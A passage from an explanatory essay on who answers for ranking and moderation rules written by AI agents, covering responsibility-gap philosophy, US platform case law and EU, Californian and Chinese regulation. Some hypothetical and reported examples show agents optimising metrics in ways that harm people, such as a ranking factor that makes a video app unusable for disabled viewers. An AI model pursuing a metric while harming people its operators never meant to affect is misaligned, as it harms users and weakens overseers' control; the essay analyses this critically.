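Yet the same engineers left speed out of the objective, and the final model was slower. People who set goals may not foresee the resulting rules, even when they have thought carefully about what they want.

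Goal-setters face a further difficulty even if they think of everything that matters. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that people's reasons, when weighed against each other, do not always favour one option. He thinks this is a problem for both tracking and tracing.

Suppose a company wants more visits and more satisfied users, and sets a limit of 1% on any increase in abuse reports. An agent finds two formulas:

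| | Visits | Satisfaction | Abuse reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula A | +0.4% | +0.1% | +0.9% |
| Formula B | +0.1% | +0.4% | no change |

Both formulas meet the two goals and respect the limit. If the company has never decided how many visits a gain in satisfaction is worth, its reasons do not determine which formula to use. The agent will still pick one, perhaps because its instructions list visits first. The choice could affect millions of people, but nobody at the company made it, and an engineer asked to justify it could only say that the formula followed the rules.

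The company could fix this case by giving each goal a weight, as Meta did, but someone would have to choose the weights, and there may be no correct choice. Alternatively, the agent could ask a person to choose when several formulas meet the goals in very different ways. That person might not have a decisive reason to prefer one formula either, but at least someone would have made the choice and could answer for it.

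The objection about foresight depends partly on how much the goal-setters have to predict, and they do not need to predict the formula. A limit on abuse reports applies equally to a formula that promotes quarrels and to one that promotes something nobody at the company has thought of. In the pricing experiments, nobody expected the programs to punish discounts, but a cap on prices would have limited the harm even if nobody understood how the programs did it. Sterz and colleagues likewise ask only for enough knowledge to recognise a risk and act on it.

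The goal-setters do need to predict the harm. A limit on abuse reports does not protect people who lose sleep because of a new formula, and a company that has never thought about sleep will not measure it. Human review is most useful here, because a reviewer can look for problems that nobody has listed. People at Kuaishou did this when they noticed that a new model's predictions were too high.

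## Who answers for a rule that no person wrote?

Suppose a video platform's agent writes a factor that gives less credit to long sessions without a tap or scroll, as in the earlier example of the sleeping viewer. The ranking model learns to favour short clips that people keep swiping through. The averages from the live test are good, so an engineer approves the change and the company launches it. A few months later, people who can barely move their hands complain that the app has become almost unusable. They used to start a long video and let it play, but now they get a stream of fifteen-second clips.

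The agent wrote the factor, but it has no money to pay compensation, and punishing it would achieve nothing. Nobody at the company intended the harm or knew about it. So it is unclear whether anyone is to blame and, if nobody is, whether the people affected are still owed anything.

### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that some harms caused by learning machines are nobody's fault. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

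1. It is just to hold people responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A learning machine can change the rules by which it acts while it is in use.
3. Its makers and operators therefore cannot always predict or control what it does.
4. So for some of the harms it causes, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory. The lift was not necessarily defective either, since a machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. Matthias thinks society will not give up such machines, so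 it has to deal with the gap in responsibility.

He thought genetic programming weakened human control even further. The designer of a neural network at least chooses its structure, whereas someone who evolves programs creates "a machine that programs itself".

The first premise is plausible, but the third is weaker for a platform than for the lift. The agent's factor stays the same between launches, and an engineer can read it. Matthias himself says rules stored as explicit symbols are less of a problem, because people can inspect and correct them. The ranking model trained on the factor is harder to inspect, but the company can still test how it treats different groups.

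The engineers also did not need to predict this particular factor, only to know that a better average can hide a loss for a small group. People are often to blame for harms whose details they could not foresee. Someone who leaves a ladder across a dark pavement knows that somebody might trip over it, even without knowing who.

Matthias adds that human supervision is sometimes impossible or too expensive. For example, a machine might diagnose lung cancer in places that have no pathologist to check the results. But the platform could have paid someone to test the new feed with disabled users. If it decided this would cost too much, somebody can be blamed for that decision.

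A smaller gap would remain if the company had tested the change on every group it could reasonably identify, and the harm arose only because the factor interacted with another change launched the same week. Everyone would have taken proper care, so nobody would deserve blame for the result. The decision to use such a system would still be open to question. Matthias accepts in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising the dangers.

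### Many hands and four gaps

Even when people have been careless, it can be hard to say who was at fault. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability for computer systems, which Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisited for machine learning. The first, the problem of many hands, arises when many people contribute to an outcome and none seems responsible for the whole. On the video platform, the prompt writer, the reviewer and the manager who chose the main metric could each reasonably have assumed that someone else was checking for harm to disabled users.

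The other three barriers give the company ways to avoid answering for harm. It can call the harm a bug, as though software errors were unavoidable, blame the computer, or own and profit from the software while disclaiming liability for what the software does.

Agents could make the problem of many hands worse by adding steps that no person performed. But they can also leave better records than people do. YouTube's agents have a journal of past experiments, whereas a manager's reasons for choosing a metric in 2019 may survive only in a few people's memories. Investigators could use such a journal to establish at least when the factor appeared and which tests it passed.

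Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of several gaps.

| Gap | What is missing | Example from the video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who can fairly be blamed | Every employee has a reasonable excuse |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own reasons and actions to others | The reviewer cannot explain why the new feed favours short clips |
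| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its actions to citizens | A school authority that uses the platform cannot tell parents why it fails disabled pupils |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and motivated to fulfil it | Nobody thought it was their job to test the feed with disabled users |

The last gap appears before any harm occurs, and the company could close it without understanding its ranking model any better. It would only have to give someone the job, the time and the authority to delay a launch.

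Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that, long before machine learning, large companies and bureaucracies could divide a decision among so many people that nobody was to blame for it. Opaque software makes this easier. If people can regularly escape blame, they have less reason to be careful, and victims are less likely to get compensation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against relying only on better explanations from software or only on new liability laws, and recommend designing the whole organisation for meaningful human control.

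### When blame falls on the nearest person

People are sometimes too quick to blame the operator of an automated system. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator to the part of a car that is built to crumple in a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control over the system can still absorb the blame, which protects the system's reputation.

Her first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline.

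Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and the managers had kept the reactor running although a clogged pipe had caused trouble for weeks. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described problems throughout the organisation, yet it contrasted human failures with equipment that was "sufficiently good".

The engineer who approved the video platform's new factor is in a similar position. The review page showed averages but no figures for disabled users, just as the control room had no gauge for the water. If newspapers reported the story, the company could truthfully say that a person had reviewed the change. The engineer might deserve some criticism for not asking who could lose from it, but whoever designed the review page and set the number of launches per week had more control over what the engineer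 was likely to notice.

Elish draws on a few famous accidents and their press coverage, so she does not show how often blame is misplaced in this way. But her cases suggest that when a company adds a human reviewer without giving that person more information or time, the reviewer may do more to protect the company from criticism than to protect users from harm.

### Is there really a gap?

Some philosophers deny that a responsibility gap exists. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cover new technology. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, say that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as its designers, manufacturers or regulators. If it is blameless, nobody has escaped blame they deserved. They think it matters more whether the machine's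 level of risk was morally acceptable.

In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Champagne describes Peter Königs's more moderate position, which accepts that responsibility gaps may arise but holds that people need not worry much about them, because anyone who was negligent, reckless or malicious is still to blame. Champagne objects that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, just as a calamity is. If assigning responsibility does good, for example by deterring carelessness, being unable to assign it must be a loss.

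Champagne's objection shows at most that a gap would be somewhat bad, which is compatible with Königs's view that it would not be very bad. It also applies only to machines that are autonomous in an unusually strong sense. Champagne writes that if a manufacturer had some input into a robot's particular act, the robot was not truly autonomous. By that standard, none of the agents that YouTube, Meta and Kuaishou describe is truly autonomous, because people set their goals, chose their data and designed their tests.

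Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare such failures to the collapse of a bridge. When a bridge collapses even though everyone took reasonable precautions, society accepts that nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for a machine if its makers had reduced the risk as far as technology allows, both overall and for each person exposed to it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to assuming the answer. Engineers have established standards of care for bridges, but people still disagree about what reasonable care would mean for software that learns.

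In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher (2022) goes further and argues that some gaps are welcome. In a tragic choice, every option involves a serious moral loss, and it may be a relief if no person has to carry the blame. This argument is hard to apply to the video platform, because the company was choosing between slightly more viewing and an app that disabled people could still use. It could have had most of both by leaving disabled users' feeds alone.

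Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that such harms leave too many people responsible, the opposite of Matthias's conclusion. He separates being to blame for a harm from having to answer for it. On his view, people must answer for a harm if they caused or helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did nothing wrong.

His main example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. They can fairly ask what happened and what care he took. Kiener then describes a self-driving car whose software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for clear conditions and speeds the car up. The owner has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash.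 Both the engineer and the owner must answer for it, and adding more contributors would not excuse either.

On this view, the video platform's prompt writer, the reviewer and the manager who chose the metric all owe the disabled users an answer, provided that guarding against such harm was part of their jobs. This is a good reply to the excuse that many others were involved. But Kiener accepts that a short statement can be enough when someone was clearly not at fault, and even twenty sincere statements of this kind would not make the app usable again. He also presents his view as the best explanation of cases like the lorry driver's and does not claim to prove it.

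Another way to close the gap is for someone to take responsibility before the harm happens. Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have argued that a person can voluntarily accept blame in advance for what a robot will do. Champagne adds that companies will put safety first only if they publicly accept real consequences beforehand. A platform could name an executive who answers for every change its agents launch. That would be fair only if the executive could stop launches, since otherwise they would be another crumple zone, blamed for changes they had no power to prevent.

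A company's profits are another reason to make it pay. The video platform gains from every good change its agents make, and it can spread the cost of the bad ones over all its revenue. A disabled user does not share the profits and cannot prevent the next mistake. This argument supports compensation even when nobody was careless, though it does not show that anyone deserves blame.

### What a company can owe without a guilty employee

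Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The actor can be an organisation, and the forum can be a court, a regulator, a parliament or anyone else the actor owes an explanation to.

This definition does not require an employee to have done anything wrong. The video platform can owe its disabled users an explanation because it ran the feed and had the power to change it. A proper explanation would include what the new factor did, why the company launched it, which groups the test covered and how many people were left worse off. The users could then ask why nobody had tested the feed with people who cannot swipe. If the answers were poor, a court or regulator might order the company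 to restore the old feed or pay damages.

The definition also helps identify what is missing when a platform appears accountable. A company that publishes its code has explained something, but it has not been held to account if nobody can ask questions or impose consequences. An appeal that software refuses within seconds also falls short, because no one has considered the user's reasons. A forum can also fail if it has the power to punish a company but lacks the information to judge it.

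A forum may still want to know whether individuals were at fault, because a company that pays for every harm may continue to employ the managers who caused it. The forum can require the company to explain itself before that investigation is complete.

### The law starts with the company

American courts work in a broadly similar way. Someone injured by an exploding bottle can sue the company that filled it without finding out which worker was careless. A company can also be negligent because of how it organised its work, even if each employee followed instructions.

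Online platforms have two defences that a bottling company usually lacks. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects much of what people and companies express, which limits the laws governments can pass and the damages courts can award. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service may not be treated as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel, the victim can generally sue the user but not the platform.

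Both defences depend partly on whether a recommendation is the platform's own or someone else's. Courts developed these defences mostly for cases where people made the decisions, even if software carried them out. Courts now have to consider software that makes more of the choice itself.

### Justice Barrett's question

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws from Florida and Texas that restricted how large platforms could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back to the lower courts, which had not considered the full range of services and activities that the laws might cover. To guide those courts, Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a platform expresses itself when it uses its own content standards to decide what appears in a feed, much as a newspaper does when it chooses which articles to print. The majority left open how the First Amendment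 applies to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and follow no such standards.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately about automation. She first imagined people at a platform who decide to remove posts that support a certain candidate and write an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects their decision, she wrote, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting without a person involved, because the algorithm carries out a choice people made.

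She then imagined owners who hand the job to an AI tool and ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights has made an expressive choice if a language model works out what counts as hateful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by two other justices, similarly asked whether decisions that even the programmers cannot explain are as expressive as human ones.

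Neither justice answered the question, so lower courts are free to decide it. The platform can reasonably reply that it chose the word "hateful", chose the model and can overrule the results. An editor who tells an assistant to leave out hateful letters has made an editorial choice, even though the assistant decides about each letter. But the word "hateful" may do very little to determine which posts are removed. Whether the model removes a bitter joke about a politician depends largely on its training, which another company may have carried out. The platform might then be claiming as its own expression a judgment that it neither made nor anticipated.

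The question is harder for the video platform's factor. The platform's managers asked the agent to increase viewing but did not tell it which videos deserve an audience. The factor looks less like an editorial standard than a response to users' behaviour, the kind of feed whose status the majority left undecided. If the managers had told the agent to promote careful journalism, they would have a much better claim to be expressing something, even if the agent had written every line.

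Such details have mattered in later rulings. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida ruled in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Citing Barrett's opinion, the judge declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties later settled, so the court never finally decided the question.

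In September 2025, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court considered a California law that restricts personalised feeds for children. The court refused to block the feed restrictions as a whole, reasoning that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on how it works. A platform that wants its feed protected as speech may therefore have to show what its ranking expresses. That could be difficult for a company whose AI agents have changed the formula a hundred times to increase viewing.

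### Whose speech is a recommendation?

*Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl in Pennsylvania. TikTok's "For You" page had recommended a video of the "Blackout Challenge", which encouraged people to choke themselves until they passed out. She tried it and died. Her mother sued, but the trial court dismissed the case under Section 230 because other people had made the videos.

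The federal appeals court for the region revived much of the case. It reasoned in three steps:

1. Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for information that someone else provided.
2. According to *Moody*, a platform that selects and arranges other people's posts is engaged in expression of its own.
3. TikTok's algorithm selected and promoted the video for Nylah, so the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, which Section 230 does not cover.

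The court suggested that the result might have been different if she had found the video through a search. It also did not decide whether TikTok was liable, so her mother still had to prove her case.

The second step is open to challenge. *Moody* was about what a government may force platforms to do, and it did not interpret Section 230. A newspaper's letters page expresses the editor's judgment, but it also publishes what readers wrote. A recommendation could likewise be both the platform's expression and the publication of someone else's video.

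Some courts treat ranking and arranging posts as part of publishing them. In *M.P. v. Meta* (2025), a federal appeals court held on this basis that Section 230 barred a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015. A platform could therefore be immune from a claim over a recommendation in South Carolina but not from the same claim in Pennsylvania.

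### Claiming the rule or disowning it

A platform can defend a feed as its own expression or as a neutral way of delivering other people's posts. Under the reasoning in *Anderson*, whatever strengthens one defence tends to weaken the other.

| What the company argues | Protection for speech | Immunity under Section 230 |
|---|---|---|
| The ranking expresses the company's judgment | Stronger | Weaker, because the recommendation is the company's own |
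| The ranking only responds to what users do | Weaker, because it may express nothing | Stronger, because the content comes from others |

The plaintiffs in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025) argued that platforms' addictive feeds had helped to radicalise the man who murdered ten people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. A New York appeals court dismissed the claims by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if the recommendations were other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were the platforms' own speech.

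But something can belong to a company without being protected speech, as a bottling company's bottles do. A court could find that an agent's factor is the platform's own conduct, which would put it outside Section 230, and also that no person used it to express a view, which would put it outside the First Amendment. The company could then have less protection than if its engineers had written the rules. No court has to accept this argument, but it follows fairly naturally from combining *Anderson* with Barrett's doubts.

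Calling something speech also does not end a lawsuit, because courts award damages for some kinds of speech, such as libel and false advertising. They would have to decide what standard applies to a recommendation that injures someone.

### Juries consider the design of feeds

Thousands of plaintiffs, including families, school districts and states, have tried to avoid the dispute over content by suing over design. They argue that features such as endless scrolling, automatic playback and constant notifications harm young people regardless of what the posts contain.

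In one of the first of these cases to go to trial, a Los Angeles jury found in March 2026 that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing their services and in failing to warn about the dangers. A 20-year-old woman said that using Instagram and YouTube compulsively since childhood had damaged her mental health. The judge had told the jurors not to hold the companies liable for what other people had posted. The jury awarded the woman $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and assigned Meta 70% of the responsibility. TikTok and Snap had settled before the trial.

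The companies disputed the verdict, and one jury's decision does not bind other courts. People had designed most of the features at issue, so the trial did not test a machine-written rule, but it is still a useful guide to how such a case might go. The jury had to decide whether each company had taken reasonable care and whether its failure to do so had been a substantial cause of the harm. It did not have to find one employee who had caused the woman's illness.

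Disabled users who sued the imaginary video platform would face much the same questions. The company would say that nobody could have predicted the agent's factor. The users could reply that the risk of harming a small group was well known and that testing for it would have cost little. They could also ask for the agent's records. If the journal showed that an early test had reduced viewing among people who used accessibility settings, the company would find it hard to claim ignorance, even if no employee had read that entry.

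The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer-protection law. That case was largely about whether Meta had misled the public about children's safety on its services. Such claims avoid much of the argument about authorship, because a company is plainly responsible for its own assurances. A platform that promised "careful human review" of every ranking change could be held liable if that promise was false, whoever wrote the change.

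### No copyright, but still liable

American copyright law does require a human author, as a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture, listing his software as its only author. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in March 2026. The appeals court did not rule out copyright for work that people make with the help of AI.

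Code that an agent wrote alone would therefore probably have no copyright in the United States. If an engineer rewrote parts of it or arranged it creatively, those contributions could qualify for copyright. A formula as short as the video platform's factor might not qualify even if an engineer had written it, because copyright does not protect ideas or methods. The company could still keep the formula as a trade secret, so a lack of copyright would not give outsiders a right to see it.

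A lack of copyright in the code would not help the company avoid liability. Copyright determines who can stop others from copying a work, whereas negligence depends on who failed to take reasonable care and whom that failure injured. A restaurant that poisons its customers cannot escape liability by showing that nobody owns the recipe. The video platform chose to run the agent's code on its own service, and it would have to answer for that choice even if anyone were free to copy the code.

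## What does regulation require when the rules keep changing?

Disabled viewers cannot sue the imaginary video platform until its new factor has harmed them. Regulation also creates duties that apply before anyone is harmed, or to every decision whether or not it does harm. Many of these duties depend on a description of the company's system, and an agent can make that description out of date within a week.

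Two rules made by agents show what the main laws require. One is the video platform's ranking change, which gives less credit to long sessions without a tap or scroll. The other is a suspension rule at a social network, where software used to suspend any account that posted more than 50 links in a day. An agent finds that a limit of 30 catches more spam, and an engineer approves the change after looking at the averages. The software then suspends a volunteer who posted 34 links to flood warnings.

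### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets the most detailed duties for both rules. Its strictest duties apply to services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. If both companies run such services, the text that the Council of the EU published in 2022 would require the following.

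| What the company owes | To whom | When | Which rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the recommender's main parameters | Users | At all times, in the terms and conditions | Ranking |
| A version of the feed without profiling | Users | At all times | Ranking |
| A statement of reasons | The suspended user | By the start of the suspension | Suspension |
| The same statement without personal data | A public database | Without undue delay | Suspension |
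| A decision on a complaint, not made by software alone | The suspended user | Without undue delay, if the user complains within six months | Suspension |
| Figures on the accuracy of automated moderation | The public | Every six months | Suspension |
| A risk assessment | Regulators, and later the public | Every year, and before some new functions | Both |
| An independent audit | Regulators, and later the public | Every year | Both |
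| An explanation of the system's design, logic and testing | Regulators | On request | Both |

The platform would probably not tell the disabled viewers about the new factor. It has to state which criteria matter most in its recommendations and why, but if its terms already mention "how long you watch and how you interact with videos", the factor fits that description and the platform does not have to change them.

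People who make long videos might lose half their audience and get no explanation. A platform must give them reasons if it demotes a video because it considers the video illegal or against its terms. Here, the ranking model shows long videos less often because it predicts a lower reward for them, which does not imply that they broke a rule.

The viewers' most useful right is to choose a feed that doesn't use profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. They might escape the factor by switching to a list of the most popular videos. But an agent could also write the rules for that list, since the DSA only prohibits profiling in it.

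The suspended volunteer has stronger rights. The network must explain the suspension by the time it starts, "regardless of why or how it was imposed". The explanation must include the facts, the term that the volunteer supposedly broke, any use of software in the decision and how to challenge the suspension. It does not have to mention that an agent chose the limit of 30, or that the limit was 50 the week before.

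This duty has an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", or roughly, spam. Flood warnings are not commercial, so the network must give the volunteer reasons. But software that has wrongly classified the volunteer as a spammer may also treat the case as exempt, so people suspended by mistake under a spam rule may get no explanation.

If the volunteer complains, qualified staff must supervise the decision, but it is unclear how much they have to do. A network might let a language model draft every reply, have one employee approve a hundred an hour, and argue that the employee supervised them all. If the X user's report is accurate and EU law applied, the company's immediate refusal of every appeal would be hard to reconcile with even this weak reading of the requirement.

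The public database could reveal problems that no individual complaint would. If suspensions for spam doubled in the week after the agent lowered the limit, a researcher could notice the increase without knowing anything about the code.

### Which changes need a risk assessment?

Very large platforms must assess each year the serious risks their services create, including discrimination and harm to users' physical or mental well-being. Making an app unusable for disabled people could count as both. Platforms must also do an assessment before they introduce functions "likely to have a critical impact" on these risks.

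The video platform could argue that one new factor in a formula is not a function, or that its impact is not critical. The second argument is hard to evaluate beforehand, because the company may not know about the harm until it looks for it. The company would need to check every change at least briefly to decide which ones need a full assessment.

Small changes also add up. Kuaishou's eight main-feed launches in three weeks raised time in the app by about 0.07% each. None would look critical, but if a company kept up this pace for a year and every gain lasted, time in the app would rise by about 10%.

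Enforcement has so far concerned the overall design of feeds. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had not properly assessed the potential harm from its addictive features, including endless scrolling, automatic playback and a highly personalised recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach of the Digital Services*, 2026). The Commission wants TikTok to adapt the recommender and could fine it up to 6% of its annual revenue, according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*. TikTok called the findings "categorically false".

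The European Commission made a second preliminary finding in November. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which someone who watches videos about sadness or body image gets more and more of them. The Commission again criticised both TikTok's risk assessment and its measures to reduce the risk. The case is directly relevant to machine-written rules because training can produce this effect even if no engineer wrote a rule to cause it.

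The legal scholar Isola (2026) argues in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* that addictive design is best understood as a configuration of the whole service, with features, user data and algorithms working together to keep people engaged. If she is right, a company could review each of an agent's changes separately and still miss the risk.

The Commission's investigation of X comes closest to testing how the DSA applies to rule changes. In January 2026 the Commission widened it to examine whether X had properly assessed the risks of its recommenders, including its switch to one based on Grok. Replacing an entire ranking system is much more clearly a critical change than adding one factor. X's fine in December 2025, the first under the DSA, did not concern ranking.

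### Data protection

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also limits automated decisions. A company may not make a decision by software alone if the decision has legal effects on a person or affects them to a similar degree. There are exceptions if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

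The order of videos in a feed will rarely affect someone this much, although the disabled viewers might have an argument. Losing an account could qualify more easily, especially for someone who earns a living from it.

A company can't necessarily avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of an automated process. In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Otherwise, the applicant might have had no right to a proper explanation from either company, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

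Suppose the social network replaces its limit on links with an agent-written spam score from 0 to 100, and moderators suspend nearly everyone who scores above 80. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself is probably the decision, even though a moderator makes each suspension. In 2023, a Dutch appeals court similarly held that Uber had dismissed drivers for suspected fraud by automated decisions, because its staff's involvement was little more than symbolic.

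The volunteer could also ask how the decision was made. In the Dun & Bradstreet case of February 2025, an Austrian customer had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract that cost 10 euros a month. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. Sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be.

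This works well for a simple machine-written rule. The network could tell the volunteer that 30 links would have been acceptable and 34 were too many. With a learned spam score, it could change one detail of the volunteer's record at a time and report which changes would have prevented the suspension. But it would have to test the model that made the decision. If an agent has replaced that model twice since then, an explanation based on the current one could be wrong. A company that wants to keep part of the explanation secret must let a regulator or court weigh its interest against the user's.

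In November 2025, as part of a package called the digital omnibus, the Commission proposed a change to Article 22. At present, a user can argue that an automated decision was not necessary for a contract because a person could have made it. The proposal would remove that argument but keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The European Parliament and the member states must agree before the change can take effect.

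### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on systems it lists as "high-risk", and most platform software is not on the list. The list covers systems for hiring people, managing workers, assessing individuals' creditworthiness and influencing how people vote, but not systems for running video feeds or suspending ordinary users. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, but the final Act left them out.

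A delivery company's system for suspending couriers is on the list because it can end a working relationship. Suppose the company's agent writes a rule that suspends any courier who declines more than six orders in an evening.

The high-risk duties do not apply to this system yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

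From December 2027, the delivery company will have to design the system so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. These people must have the necessary training and authority. The Act also requires the design to help them stay aware of automation bias, but it does not limit how many suspensions one person may supervise.

Before using the system, the company must also assess whether it meets the Act's requirements. The company must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that it did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

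For example, the original assessment could state that the agent may set the limit anywhere between four and eight declined orders, and explain how the company will check each new limit for errors and discrimination. A change from six to five would then be part of the plan. If the agent instead began suspending couriers for cycling slowly, that change would fall outside the plan and could discriminate against older couriers, so the company would probably have to assess the system again.

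A separate provision exempts changes that a company has planned in advance and documented, but only for systems that continue to learn while in use. It is unclear whether a system "learns" if another program rewrites its code, and how specific the plan must be. If a plan allowed every change that passed the agent's own tests, the exemption would be almost unlimited. For systems that manage workers, the company normally does the assessment itself, so no outside body has to approve the plan first.

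### Suspending people from work

The EU's Platform Work Directive gives couriers and drivers stronger protection against automated suspension. According to Mondaq's *EU Platform Work Directive*, the directive applies to businesses that organise paid work through a website or app at a customer's request and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions. It therefore covers the delivery company but not the volunteer's social network.

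Under the directive, a person has to make the decision to suspend or dismiss a courier. The company must give written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. If the courier asks for a review, the company has two weeks to reply.

The directive also requires the company to tell workers in advance about changes that affect their working conditions. According to Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), the company must also inform and consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or changes one substantially. Moving the limit from six declined orders to five would affect working conditions, so the company should tell couriers first. Whether it would also have to consult their representatives depends on what counts as substantial.

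Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and most were late. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, adds Lithuania to the states that met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted some of the requirements. Germany had not published a draft by late September, according to Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), and still had not done so by late November.

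The delay matters because a directive generally creates duties for private companies only through national law. If software suspends a courier in Berlin in December 2026, the courier would have to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law. The Commission can take late governments to court, which may lead to large fines, but a fine would not restore the courier's account. Human Rights Watch notes that Germany had to pay €34 million in 2025 for its delay with a different directive.

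California adopted a weaker rule in September 2026. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), bars an employer from relying only on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must corroborate the result and the employee must receive written notice. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027.

The law allows the reviewer to corroborate the result with the same data that the software used. Suppose a warehouse's scanner fails to record half of a worker's parcels, and the software recommends dismissing her for working slowly. A reviewer who looks only at the scanner data will find support for the recommendation. Talking to her supervisor might reveal the error, but the law only permits the reviewer to do this and does not require it.

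The National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* notes that the law does not define relying "primarily" on a system. Employers have some reason to be cautious, because once the evidence shows that they used an automated system for a decision, they must prove that they did not rely primarily on it or that they followed the rules. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can also sue and ask for punitive damages. The law gives employees no right to sue for damages themselves, but they can complain to the Labor Commissioner.

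Many couriers and drivers will get no protection from the law because they are not employees. The National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would have covered independent contractors. The California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026) shows that in June 2026 the new bill still restricted "deactivation" decisions as well as dismissals. The final version dropped "deactivation" from the main prohibition but left it in the section on the burden of proof. A driver who complained to the Labor Commissioner might use that section to argue for a wider reading, but the definition of an employee would still be an obstacle.

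### China's algorithm register

Kuaishou's main service is subject to Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. Companies whose services can influence public opinion must file information with the government within ten working days of starting the service. The filing includes the type of algorithm, its field of use and the company's own assessment of it. If this information changes, the company must update the filing within ten working days.

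AgentX's formula for post-consumption value probably did not require Kuaishou to update its filing with the regulator. The formula gave more weight to videos that people share, save or replay, but the feed remained a personalised recommender of short videos. Kuaishou would have to update the filing if the formula made something in it untrue, such as a detailed statement about which signals the feed uses. A company that files only a general description can therefore let its agents change far more without telling the regulator.

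Other duties under Chinese law do not depend on the filing. Companies must regularly review their algorithms and let users turn off personalised recommendations, and they may not use models that lead people into addiction or excessive spending. These duties apply whether an engineer or an agent wrote the formula, although a company that changes its formula every week will find it harder to review it thoroughly.

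### Does it matter who wrote the rule?

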